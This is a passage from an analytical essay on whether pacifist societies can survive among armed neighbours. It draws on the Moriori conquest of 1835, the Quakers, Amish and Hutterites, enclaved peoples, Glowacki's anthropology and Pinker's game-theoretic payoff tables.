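The invaders were two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. Waikato Māori had recently defeated them in war and driven them from their home in Taranaki, on the North Island, and they did not feel safe in their new settlements around Wellington. A man who had visited the Chathams told them that the islands were full of food and that the people "do not understand how to fight, and they have no weapons". A Ngāti Tama elder later said this story persuaded them to go. The tribes also needed food and a refuge, but the story supports Cowen and Kling's objection that a reputation for pacifism attracts aggressors.

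In November 1835 the two tribes seized a trading ship, the *Rodney*, and about 900 people crossed in two voyages. Many were ill when they landed, and the Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health. The newcomers then walked the islands to claim land, as their custom allowed, and killed the few Moriori who resisted.

About 1,000 Moriori met at Te Awapātiki, on the main island. The New Zealand Government's account dates the council to early 1836, though others place it in 1835. Te Ara describes a council of 1,000 men, but a population of under 1,700 is very unlikely to have included that many men. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, argued that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with the gods. After three days the council decided to offer peace and a share of the land. The invaders attacked as soon as the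 Moriori returned to their villages.

The younger men may have been right that they could win. In the earlier model of a war between two populations that grow equally fast, 1,650 defenders survive an attack by 900 people if they kill more than about 0.55 attackers for each person they lose. The Moriori knew the islands, and the invaders had no reinforcements nearby. But achieving that rate would have been hard for people with no weapons and no experience of war, against invaders who had survived a war fought with muskets. Resistance could also have ended in a larger massacre.

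### How many died, and of what?

In 2001 the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates claims against the Crown, reported on the case and summarised its findings in its newsletter, *Te Manutukutuku*. An NZ Herald report gives figures from a list of the dead that Moriori elders sent to the government in 1862. The sources describe a disaster of the same scale, though some of their numbers differ.

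| | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moriori in 1835 | About 1,600 | Waitangi Tribunal |
| Killed in the invasion | 226 | Elders' list, in the NZ Herald |
| | About 300 | Māori accounts from the 1870s, in the New Zealand Government's deed |
| Enslaved | 1,200 to 1,300 | Waitangi Tribunal |
| Died of "despair" | 1,366 | Elders' list, in the NZ Herald |
| All deaths, 1835–63 | 1,561 | Elders' records, in Te Ara |
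| Survivors in 1861 | 160 | New Zealand Government |
| Survivors in 1862 | 101 | Te Ara |

Most of the deaths came after the conquest. The invaders worked the Moriori to exhaustion, beat them, and forbade them to marry or have children. They stopped killing slaves only in the 1840s, after Christian teachers arrived. Moriori elders attributed most of the later deaths to *kongenge*, a deep despair.

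Disease also killed many Moriori. Influenza and measles struck the islands in 1838 and 1840, killing Māori too. The ban on having children would have reduced the population even without epidemics. If 1,300 people had no children and 3 per cent of them died each year, about 590 would be left after 26 years. Only 101 were left, which would require more than 9 per cent to die each year. The true rate was probably a little lower, because the invaders took some Moriori to other islands. Nobody can divide the extra deaths neatly between slavery and disease, because hunger and overwork make infections deadlier.

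Armed peoples in the region also suffered terribly. By a common estimate, the wars that Māori tribes fought with muskets in these decades killed 20,000 out of perhaps 100,000 people, about the same proportion as the Moriori lost in the invasion itself. Afterwards, victors on the mainland often married into the defeated tribe to strengthen their claim to its land, but on the Chathams they generally refused to marry Moriori. They may have despised people who would not fight, though they also called the Moriori "blackfellows", a word they had picked up from sealers.

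The British could have ended the slavery much sooner. Their representative in New Zealand warned in 1836 that the expedition would probably lead to the islanders' "extermination or enslavement", and the authorities in New South Wales did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but stationed no official there until 1855. A magistrate proclaimed the slaves free in 1863.

In 1870 a court decided who owned the land. Toenga, a Māori witness from Ngāti Mutunga, testified, "I took possession of the land & also the people." The Moriori based their claim on their long occupation and their law of peace. The judge gave great weight to conquests made before 1840 and awarded the Māori more than 97 per cent of the land, although nearly all of them had gone home to Taranaki by then. The Moriori received less than 3 per cent, and many had to leave.

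### A people declared extinct

By 1901 only 31 Moriori lived on the main island, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, and their language was no longer in everyday use. New Zealand Geographic's *Moriori, a pride reborn* reports that newspapers announced the extinction of the Moriori in 1933, when Tommy Solomon, the last person known to have only Moriori ancestors, died. A government magazine for schools taught children that the Moriori had been an inferior race. Many descendants hid their ancestry or never learned of it.

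The Moriori revival began around 1980. In 2005, Moriori opened a meeting house on the main island, where children performed the ceremony of handing back the weapons. Guenzler (2025), in *Pacific cultures*, described plans for the first Moriori language week that November and put the number of people who identify as Moriori at about 1,000. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for treaty settlements, reports 1,732 people on the tribal register (872 adults and 860 children).

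The Crown signed a settlement with the Moriori in February 2020. It apologised for failing to end their enslavement, returned eight sites and paid $18 million. The invaders' descendants also have claims against the Crown, because Britain annexed the islands without consulting them either. The New Zealand Government's *Advancing Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri settlement* (2026) announced the first reading of a bill that would give them an apology and $18 million, including $5 million for their culture. The Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri Iwi Trust told its members in its *Ratification Information Booklet 2026* that their people "are not simply villains in someone else's history". A day after the settlement bill's first reading, Parliament took up another bill that would give the two peoples joint ownership of the lagoon bed, according to the New Zealand Government's *Progressing shared redress between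 Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri* (2026).

The Moriori suffered all four fates to some degree. Invaders killed many of them and ruled the rest, a court gave away their land, and they lost their language. Yet they never gave up their law against killing. Their descendants are proud that no Moriori killed a single Māori, and in the 2020 deed they reject the description "conquered people" for that reason. That is a real achievement for anyone who would rather lose than kill, but the Moriori suffered enormously for it, and their revival happened in a country with courts, police and an army.

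Moriori leaders openly acknowledge that refusing to fight harmed their people. In *Moriori*, a lecture to New Zealand Quakers subtitled "Peace at All Costs?", Solomon (2020) stressed that the subtitle was a question. He quoted the historian Michael King that non-violence works "only against an adversary who shares your conscience". He also said that Moriori would no longer let others treat them as a "door mat", and described spending 25 years in courts and tribunals over fishing rights. Taking a neighbour to court is compatible with Nunuku's Law, but it depends on a state that can enforce the judgment.

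### Pennsylvania under the Quakers

The English Quaker William Penn founded Pennsylvania in 1682 and gave it no militia. He bought land from the Lenape, who lived there, and the colony avoided war with its Indian neighbours for about seventy years. Its Quaker politicians were not strict pacifists in office, since their courts hanged murderers. They also governed under the British Crown, whose forces would have opposed any French attempt to take the colony.

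Fair dealing ended before Quaker government did. In 1737 Penn's sons used a dubious old deed to take a large area from the Lenape. In 1755, after the French and their Indian allies defeated a British army near what is now Pittsburgh, Lenape and Shawnee war parties attacked settlers in the colony's west. By then most Pennsylvanians were not Quakers, and many demanded protection. The assembly voted money for defence, and in April 1756 the governor declared war on the Lenape and offered bounties for their scalps. Six Quakers resigned from the assembly that June, and others did not stand in the next election.

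The Quakers gave up power in Pennsylvania because they would not run a war, but they were never conquered, and they kept their land, their meetings and their principles. Their case shows how a pacifist government can lose power without losing a battle, if it lets in newcomers who do not share its beliefs and gives them the vote. The Lenape, who did fight, lost nearly all their land in the region over the following decades. This does not show that refusing to fight is safer than fighting, because the Quakers belonged to the stronger side.

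### Amish and Hutterite growth

The Amish and the Hutterites descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who baptised only adults and in many cases refused to bear arms. European rulers drowned, burned and expelled them. The Amish began to move to Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century, and no Amish congregation is left in Europe.

Pacifist societies have done well in North America. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived there in June 2026, up 32 per cent since 2017. Very few outsiders convert, but couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults.

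If an Amish couple has five children and 85 per cent of them stay Amish, the couple adds 4.25 members to the next generation. In the earlier table of losses to conquest, four were enough to offset losing half of a people's groups in every generation. The Amish could therefore survive a rate of conquest that would quickly wipe out most peoples, as long as their children had somewhere to live. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, on land that they could buy and that armed states protect. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that they are also exempt from any military draft in the United States.

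The Hutterites, who hold their property in common, came much closer to disappearing. Thousands lived in Moravia in the late sixteenth century, but the Habsburgs expelled them in 1622, and in Hungary the authorities later pressed the remaining Hutterites to become Catholics. The group that fled over the mountains to Wallachia in 1767 had fewer than 100 members. If they had died on the way, the Hutterites would now be an example of a pacifist people that vanished. Instead, the group moved on to Russia and then, in the 1870s, to the United States, where about 400 people settled in colonies. Today there are more than 50,000 Hutterites.

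Protectors can also turn on pacifists or fall from power. In 1918 two Hutterite brothers died after the United States Army imprisoned them for refusing to serve, and most Hutterite colonies moved to Canada. In southern Ukraine, the Mennonites, another Anabaptist people, had prospered for more than a century under the tsars. When the state collapsed after the Russian Revolution, armed bands killed several hundred of them. Some Mennonites had formed self-defence units, which many Mennonite leaders later condemned as wrong and provocative.

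### Isolated and enclaved peoples

Anthropologists have found a similar pattern elsewhere. In *The evolution of peace* (2024), the anthropologist Luke Glowacki argues that small societies live without war mainly because they are isolated or subordinate to stronger neighbours. He cites Stephen Younger's study of Polynesia before European contact, which found that the most peaceful societies had fewer than 1,000 people and lived more than 100 kilometres from their nearest neighbours. The Copper Inuit of Arctic Canada, a common example of a peaceful people, had 500 miles of barren coast between them and the next group. Inuit who lived closer to other groups often fought and suffered heavy losses.

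The Moriori were a larger society than Younger's peaceful societies but even more isolated. Their isolation kept them safe until other people had ships that could reach them. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama crossed in a European vessel, and the Moriori had no way to foresee the distant change in technology that made this possible.

Other peaceful peoples live among stronger neighbours, often in forests or mountains where they have retreated. Jürg Helbling calls these societies "enclaves" and thinks that most small societies without war are enclaves. Elman Service wrote in 1971 that hunting and gathering bands surrounded by powerful neighbours would be better called "The Helpless People" or "The Defeated People", since their neighbours would punish any breach of the peace.

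Glowacki lists the Hadza, the Mbuti, the Batek and the Amish among the enclaved peoples that others use as models of peacefulness. His list has nine names, but two of them, !Kung and Ju/'hoansi, refer to overlapping groups, so it contains fewer than nine independent cases.

The Semai of the Malay Peninsula are the best-studied example. They farm and hunt in the hills, and Malay slave raiders preyed on them in the nineteenth century. Robert Dentan, who lived with them, reported that they teach their children to fear strangers. He heard one Semai man, aiming an imaginary rifle, say that with weapons his people would drive the Malays off their land. Dentan wrote that the Semai had learned that "counterviolence is useless", but that they had fought back in the past when conditions were favourable. On this evidence, many Semai avoid fighting because they expect to lose, just as a weak Hawk does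 better to give way to a strong one.

### Is peacefulness a choice?

Other anthropologists think this explanation leaves out what peaceful peoples believe. According to an online encyclopedia of peaceful societies, the Semai view of the world "does not include any violence". Clayton and Carole Robarchek, who lived with the Semai, compared them with the Waorani of Ecuador. Both peoples lived in rainforest, in small settlements without chiefs, and both gardened and hunted with blowpipes. Yet the Semai had hardly any killings, while about 60 per cent of Waorani deaths over several generations were violent. The Robarcheks concluded that the difference came from what each people believed and valued. In the late 1950s, missionaries and Waorani women who had returned from outside began offering a way to end the feuds, and the Waorani gave up most of their killing within a few years.

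The Waorani are also evidence that having stronger neighbours isn't enough to make a people peaceful. They too were surrounded by outsiders with guns, and they speared many of those who came near. Weakness gives a people a reason to avoid fighting, but many weak peoples have fought anyway.

Selection could produce the pattern that Service and Helbling describe even if weakness never made anyone peaceful. Suppose that 20 small peoples live in the hills above a powerful kingdom. Ten raid its villages and ten run away whenever soldiers come. If the kingdom destroys eight of the raiding peoples and only two of the others, eight of the ten surviving peoples will be peaceful. A visitor a century later might conclude that defeat had made them so, when in fact the kingdom had destroyed most of the raiders. In a refuge like this, selection favours refusing to fight, the opposite of what Schmookler's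 parable leads people to expect.

Whether a people refuses to fight out of principle or weakness is clearer when it has a chance of winning. The Semai sometimes fought when the odds improved, so they are a doubtful example of principle. The Moriori are a much stronger example. They adopted their law against killing when they had no powerful neighbours to fear, and they kept it when they outnumbered their enemies. The Amish have refused to fight for three centuries, although in North America they have seldom faced an invader. So some societies do refuse to fight on principle, but they seem to be fewer than the peoples listed as peaceful.

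### What would a fair test need?

These cases cannot show how much refusing to fight adds to a society's danger. Measuring that would require comparing the share of pacifist societies that were conquered with the share of armed societies that were. Looking only at conquered societies would be misleading because most of them were armed, as would looking only at survivors, since many surviving pacifist societies had a protector or were surrounded by ocean.

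Suppose that a historian has a complete record of 200 societies over two centuries and counts how many lost their independence.

| | Pacifist societies that lost | Armed societies that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 of 16 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Large | 1 of 4 (25%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| All | 9 of 20 (45%) | 60 of 180 (33%) |

In this example, the pacifists lost more often overall, but only because more of them were small. Pacifist societies did no worse than armed societies of the same size, so refusing to fight made no difference. The real figures could point either way, but they would also need to be broken down by size.

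Missing records can distort the result as much as size does. If four of the nine defeated pacifist societies left no trace, the historian would know of only 16 pacifist societies, of which 5, or 31 per cent, lost. Pacifists would then appear slightly safer than armed societies. Archaeologists who find a vanished people's houses can seldom tell whether those people refused to fight or fought and lost. We know what the Moriori decided, and why, because survivors wrote it down and a colonial government kept their letters. If the ships had come two centuries earlier, there might be no record of the council's meeting.

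There are at least a few estimates for armed societies, such as the one for New Guinea clans. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable figure for pacifist societies, and there may be too few known cases to do so. Some of these pacifist societies also had peaceful neighbours, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of their customs.

A fair count would also treat the four fates separately. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama fought, but they lost their home in Taranaki to other Māori and their independence on the Chathams to Britain. The Moriori also lost their land and independence, after refusing to fight. A historian who counted only land and independence would record the same result for all three peoples, although only the Moriori lost more than nine-tenths of their population.

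## What lets peaceful societies last among armed ones?

Most of the pacifist peoples that survived had a protector, an ocean between them and potential attackers, or a refuge to retreat to. In Schmookler's parable, no authority stands above the societies, and violence spreads because attackers gain from it. A protector supplies that authority, and an ocean can make an attack not worth the effort.

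### The Pacifist's Dilemma

*The Pacifist's Dilemma* (Pinker, 2011) combines the two conditions in one payoff table, a prisoner's dilemma in which the loser loses far more than the winner gains.

| | Neighbour keeps the peace | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the peace** | 5, 5 | −100, 10 |
| **Attack** | 10, −100 | −50, −50 |

In Pinker's model, attacking is the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so he calls unilateral pacifism a losing strategy. But peace gives the highest combined payoff, because a victim loses ten times what the attacker gains. Pinker uses these arbitrary numbers to describe five things that he thinks have reduced violence: governments, trade, the influence of women, sympathy and reason.

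A government can fine attackers. Pinker suggests a fine of three times what an attacker gains over keeping the peace, so the fine in this example is 15. Trade adds to what both sides earn from peace, say by 20 each. The influence of women reduces both the value of victory and the pain of defeat, since Pinker supposes that 80 per cent of each is male pride, which women would not count. Sympathy and reason both lead people to count the other side's payoff as their own.

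| Change | If the neighbour keeps the peace: peace / attack | If the neighbour attacks: peace / attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 10 | −100 / −50 | Attack |
| Fine of 15 | 5 / −5 | −100 / −65 | Whatever the neighbour does |
| Trade worth 20 | 25 / 10 | −100 / −50 | Whatever the neighbour does |
| Pride no longer counts | 5 / 2 | −20 / −50 | Peace |
| Full sympathy | 10 / −90 | −90 / −100 | Peace |

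The fine and the trade make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Two societies that trust each other have no reason to attack, but a society that expects an attack still does better by fighting. With either change, a society must be nearly 80 per cent sure that its neighbour will keep the peace before doing the same is the better choice. Raising the value of trade to 100 lowers that figure to about 34 per cent. No amount of trade lowers it to zero, because a society gains nothing from trade if its neighbour attacks.

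A government can go further by fining violence. A fine of more than 50 makes peace the better choice whether or not the other side attacks, although it would also punish people for fighting back. Protecting victims avoids that problem. With a fine of 15, peace is the better choice in both cases if the police can keep a victim's loss below 65. But a ruler who takes 15 from everyone, peaceful or not, doesn't make peace a better choice, because attacking keeps the same advantage over it.

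The argument about pride works only if pride is more than half of what is at stake. Pride was surely a small part of what the Moriori lost. Pinker accepts that less warlike values may be a luxury where invaders could arrive at any time.

A society needs much less sympathy to leave a peaceful neighbour alone than to stay peaceful towards one that attacks. If it gives its neighbour's payoff 5 per cent of the weight it gives its own, it will not attack a peaceful neighbour. It would need to give that payoff more than 83 per cent to stay peaceful towards an attacker.

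Strict pacifists keep the peace whatever their own payoffs are, so their safety depends on their neighbour's. If the Highlanders know that the Lowlanders will never attack, they have nothing to fear, and a fine or a gain from trade of just over 5 is enough to make peace their best choice. A modest fine or gain from trade can therefore protect known pacifists even where it would not reassure two armed societies that fear each other. But it would not protect them from a neighbour with more to gain. If victory were worth 60 to the Highlanders instead of 10, the fine or the gain from trade would have to exceed 55.

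### Governments and trade in practice

Pinker estimates that violent deaths fell fivefold when bands and tribes came under the first states, and that homicide in Europe fell another thirtyfold as kingdoms took control of law enforcement. The fivefold figure depends partly on estimates of prehistoric violence that later research has disputed. Glowacki cites more direct evidence from peoples who stopped fighting soon after a colonial government arrived. Among the Gebusi of New Guinea, the homicide rate eventually fell to zero. The Enga, also in New Guinea, said they stopped because they did not want to lose the salt and steel axes the Australians brought, so trade may explain some of the peace usually credited to courts and police.

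Countries have no government above them. Federal Union wants to create one, arguing that nonviolence will not succeed without institutions that prevent the use of force. Pinker considers world government a fantasy and puts more hope in international organisations, sanctions and lightly armed peacekeepers.

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. Federal Union compares violence to shoplifting, which department stores never fully stop because searching every customer would drive shoppers away. In Pinker's table, a fine of 15 deters an attack on a pacifist neighbour if the chance of being fined is more than one in three. Some attackers will still take the risk, and pacifists will not fight them off.

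The evidence on whether trade prevents war is mixed. Pinker reports that countries that trade with each other are less likely to go to war, other things being equal. But the New York Journal of Books' review of *Why We Fight*, by the economist Christopher Blattman, points out that the great powers of 1914 fought even though they depended on each other economically. Both findings are consistent with the table, because trade gives a government a reason to keep the peace only while it expects its neighbour to do the same.

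### When a few people can start a war

The discussion so far has treated each society as making a single choice. Glowacki argues that in small societies without rulers, individuals start wars, often without telling anyone else. A few young men ambush one or two people and go home. They run little risk. The Waorani, for example, could not remember a raid among themselves in which the victims killed or even badly hurt a raider. Raiders may gain loot, revenge and status. The victims' relatives seldom know who the attackers were, so they take revenge on anyone from the raiders' group. That group also loses trade and has to abandon land near the border. During Glowacki's fieldwork in East Africa, one settlement left its sorghum to rot just before the harvest because it feared a raid.

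In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war left the fighters worse off but benefited their group. If Glowacki is right, though, small societies have war because their members cannot stop each other from fighting, even when nearly all of them would be better off at peace.

Suppose five men from a village of 200 go on a raid and each gains 10. The village then loses 200 in a revenge attack, an average of 1 per person. Each raider is still 9 ahead, while the village as a whole has a net loss of 150. To stop the next raid, the village would have to take more than 9 from each raider.

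Glowacki thinks lasting peace has four requirements. People must be able to tolerate strangers, and they must have something to gain from meeting them. They need norms against attacking the other group, and some way to punish those who break them. They also need ways to settle disputes, because one killing can otherwise start a long series of reprisals. Leaders and mediators make it much easier to enforce these norms and settle disputes.

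The punishments can be harsh. When about 150 young Daasanach in south-western Ethiopia planned a war, men of other age groups beat the youngest with sticks until they gave up the plan. An elder of the neighbouring Erbore said his people had made peace by letting their enemies kill two Erbore men.

Even elaborate peacemaking may fail. In August 2011 the Daasanach and the Hamar, who were grazing their cattle together during a drought, buried weapons and slaughtered sheep to seal a peace. On 17 September a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man dead at a shared watering hole. A week later, five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge.

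In Glowacki's account, fear of revenge is one of the main reasons a village has to restrain its young men. Pacifists take no revenge, so they lack this protection. If the victims in the example do nothing, the raid leaves the raiders' village 50 better off. But if the victims stop trading with the village, and that trade was worth 1 to each villager, the village loses as much as it would have lost to a revenge attack. A pacifist people with something to sell can therefore give its neighbours a reason to control their raiders, as long as the raiders can't take the goods by force.

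### The same institutions can make war

An elder with enough authority to stop a raid also has enough to organise one. Glowacki argues that chiefdoms can therefore make firmer peace and wage bigger wars than bands, and that states can do both to a greater degree than chiefdoms. Glowacki knew an elder whom aid organisations regarded as an advocate of peace. More than once the elder came back from a peace meeting and soon afterwards urged his people to attack their neighbours, and he later died leading a raid.

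In one of the thirty commentaries published with Glowacki's article, the philosopher Michael Antony replied that this is just an example of how people can use most skills for good or evil. He added that some features of peacemaking might make war less likely without making it deadlier, and that nothing in the argument rules out ending war altogether. Glowacki hopes people will design institutions that can withstand those who profit from violence, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

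Many commentators disputed Glowacki's dates. He finds evidence of trade between groups from about 300,000 years ago but thinks that peace in his sense began only around 100,000 years ago, when people had the institutions to enforce it. Antony and others think it began much earlier. The disagreement depends largely on Glowacki's definition of peace, which requires friendly, regular contact. Antony would also say that two groups are at peace if they want to be left alone and respect each other's territory. Most pacifist peoples would be satisfied with that, though Glowacki calls it avoidance.

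Anne Pisor and colleagues raised the more serious problem that some of Glowacki's best examples don't fit his definition of peace. That definition excludes harmony that rests on the threat of violence, but in these examples states ended raiding by threatening to punish it. Pisor's team proposed calling this "external pacification" instead, and Glowacki agreed they had a point.

Other commentators thought Glowacki relied too much on physical punishment. One, Huang, argued that damaging a person's reputation may work better. Glowacki answered that reputation often seems too weak by itself. The East African raiders he knew worried more about people no longer giving them livestock than about their reputation. Strict pacifists could use that penalty too, since it only requires them to withhold a gift.

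Ants can keep the peace with less punishment. Robinson, Rodrigues and Barker's *Is peace a human phenomenon?* describes species in which separate nests share resources peacefully for long periods. Workers in a colony of close relatives gain from a successful fight only through their queen, so they have little personal reason to start one. Among people, young men often have the most to gain from fighting. But other ants fight wars that are often deadlier than human ones. Aligning everyone's interests within a group prevents war only if the group as a whole loses by fighting, and it may not lose if its neighbours never fight back.

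### Neighbours that do not fight each other

*Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (Fry, Souillac and colleagues, 2021) examines peace systems, which are clusters of neighbouring societies that do not make war on one another. One is a group of ten tribes on the upper Xingu River in Brazil. They speak languages from four families, but they trade, intermarry and hold ceremonies together. Another is the Nordic countries, which have not fought each other since 1815, even when Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905.

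The researchers searched books and articles for well-documented cases and found 16, ranging from bands of foragers to nations. They compared these with 30 societies and their neighbours, chosen at random from a standard list of 186 cultures. They rated every case from 1 (none) to 4 (strong or many) on eight features they expected to promote peace.

| Feature | Peace systems | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
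| Values and norms against war | 3.67 | 2.84 |
| Shared identity | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Leadership for peace | 3.05 | 2.61 |
| Trade, marriage and other ties | 3.03 | 2.49 |
| Dependence on each other | 3.01 | 2.33 |
| Peaceful myths, rituals and symbols | 2.99 | 2.50 |
| Institutions above the member societies | 2.91 | 2.47 |
| Ways to manage conflict | 2.78 | 2.55 |

The last two differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is surprising, because Federal Union and Glowacki would expect those features to matter a great deal. However, with only 16 peace systems, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Fry and colleagues also suggest that common institutions may matter mainly in larger and more complex societies.

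A machine-learning analysis ranked norms against war as the most useful feature for telling peace systems apart from the comparison group. This does not show that such norms cause peace. People who have not fought their neighbours for generations are likely to come to see war with them as wrong, and a writer describing a peaceful region is likely to mention its peaceful values. The researchers also compiled a special reading list for each peace system but used only a fixed set of main sources for the comparison group, so they may have found more signs of peacefulness in the peace systems partly because they looked harder there.

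In Fry and colleagues' sample, trade usually grew after peace. The five Iroquois nations of north-eastern North America hardly traded until they formed their confederacy, and Italy united politically before it united economically. The European Union is the only clear case in the sample of people deliberately using trade to create peace.

States that united often had a common enemy first. Fear of Austria helped unite Italy, and foreign threats helped unite the Swiss cantons. George Washington thought Georgia, with powerful Indian nations behind it and the Spanish beside it, would be wicked or insane not to want a strong central government.

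Most peace systems are weak evidence for pacifism. The Iroquois kept the peace among themselves while fighting other peoples. Fry and colleagues count the United States as a peace system since 1865, when the Union defeated the states that had tried to secede. Some members of peace systems, such as the Semai, come closer to pacifism, but the Semai are an enclaved people with stronger neighbours. The study does show that armed societies can live side by side for generations without attacking each other.

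### Who does the enforcing?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker describes every act of violence as involving an aggressor, a victim and a bystander. The bystander may use force to stop the fight, and Pinker calls that force "law". Strict pacifists can benefit from such law, but they cannot use that force themselves.

An unarmed society can live safely inside a peace system if other members defend it. The Åland Islands, between Sweden and Finland, are demilitarised and neutral, but they belong to Finland, which has an army. Iceland has no army either, but it is a member of NATO. In both cases the protectors have their own reasons to help. The Moriori had no such protector when Māori groups invaded their islands in 1835.

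Neighbours could also punish an aggressor without violence. Suppose the Highlanders have nine neighbours, including the Lowlanders, and trade with each is worth 1 to them. Attacking the Lowlanders would earn them 5 more than staying at peace. If six or more of the other eight neighbours stopped trading with them in response, they would lose at least 6, so the attack wouldn't pay.

A boycott works only if the Highlanders cannot attack the neighbours who join it. If all nine are unarmed and submit, the Highlanders can conquer them all and gain 45, leaving nobody to boycott them. A boycott therefore protects a pacifist people among armed neighbours much better than it protects a whole region of pacifists, unless the pacifists can make themselves as hard to govern as Sharp recommended.
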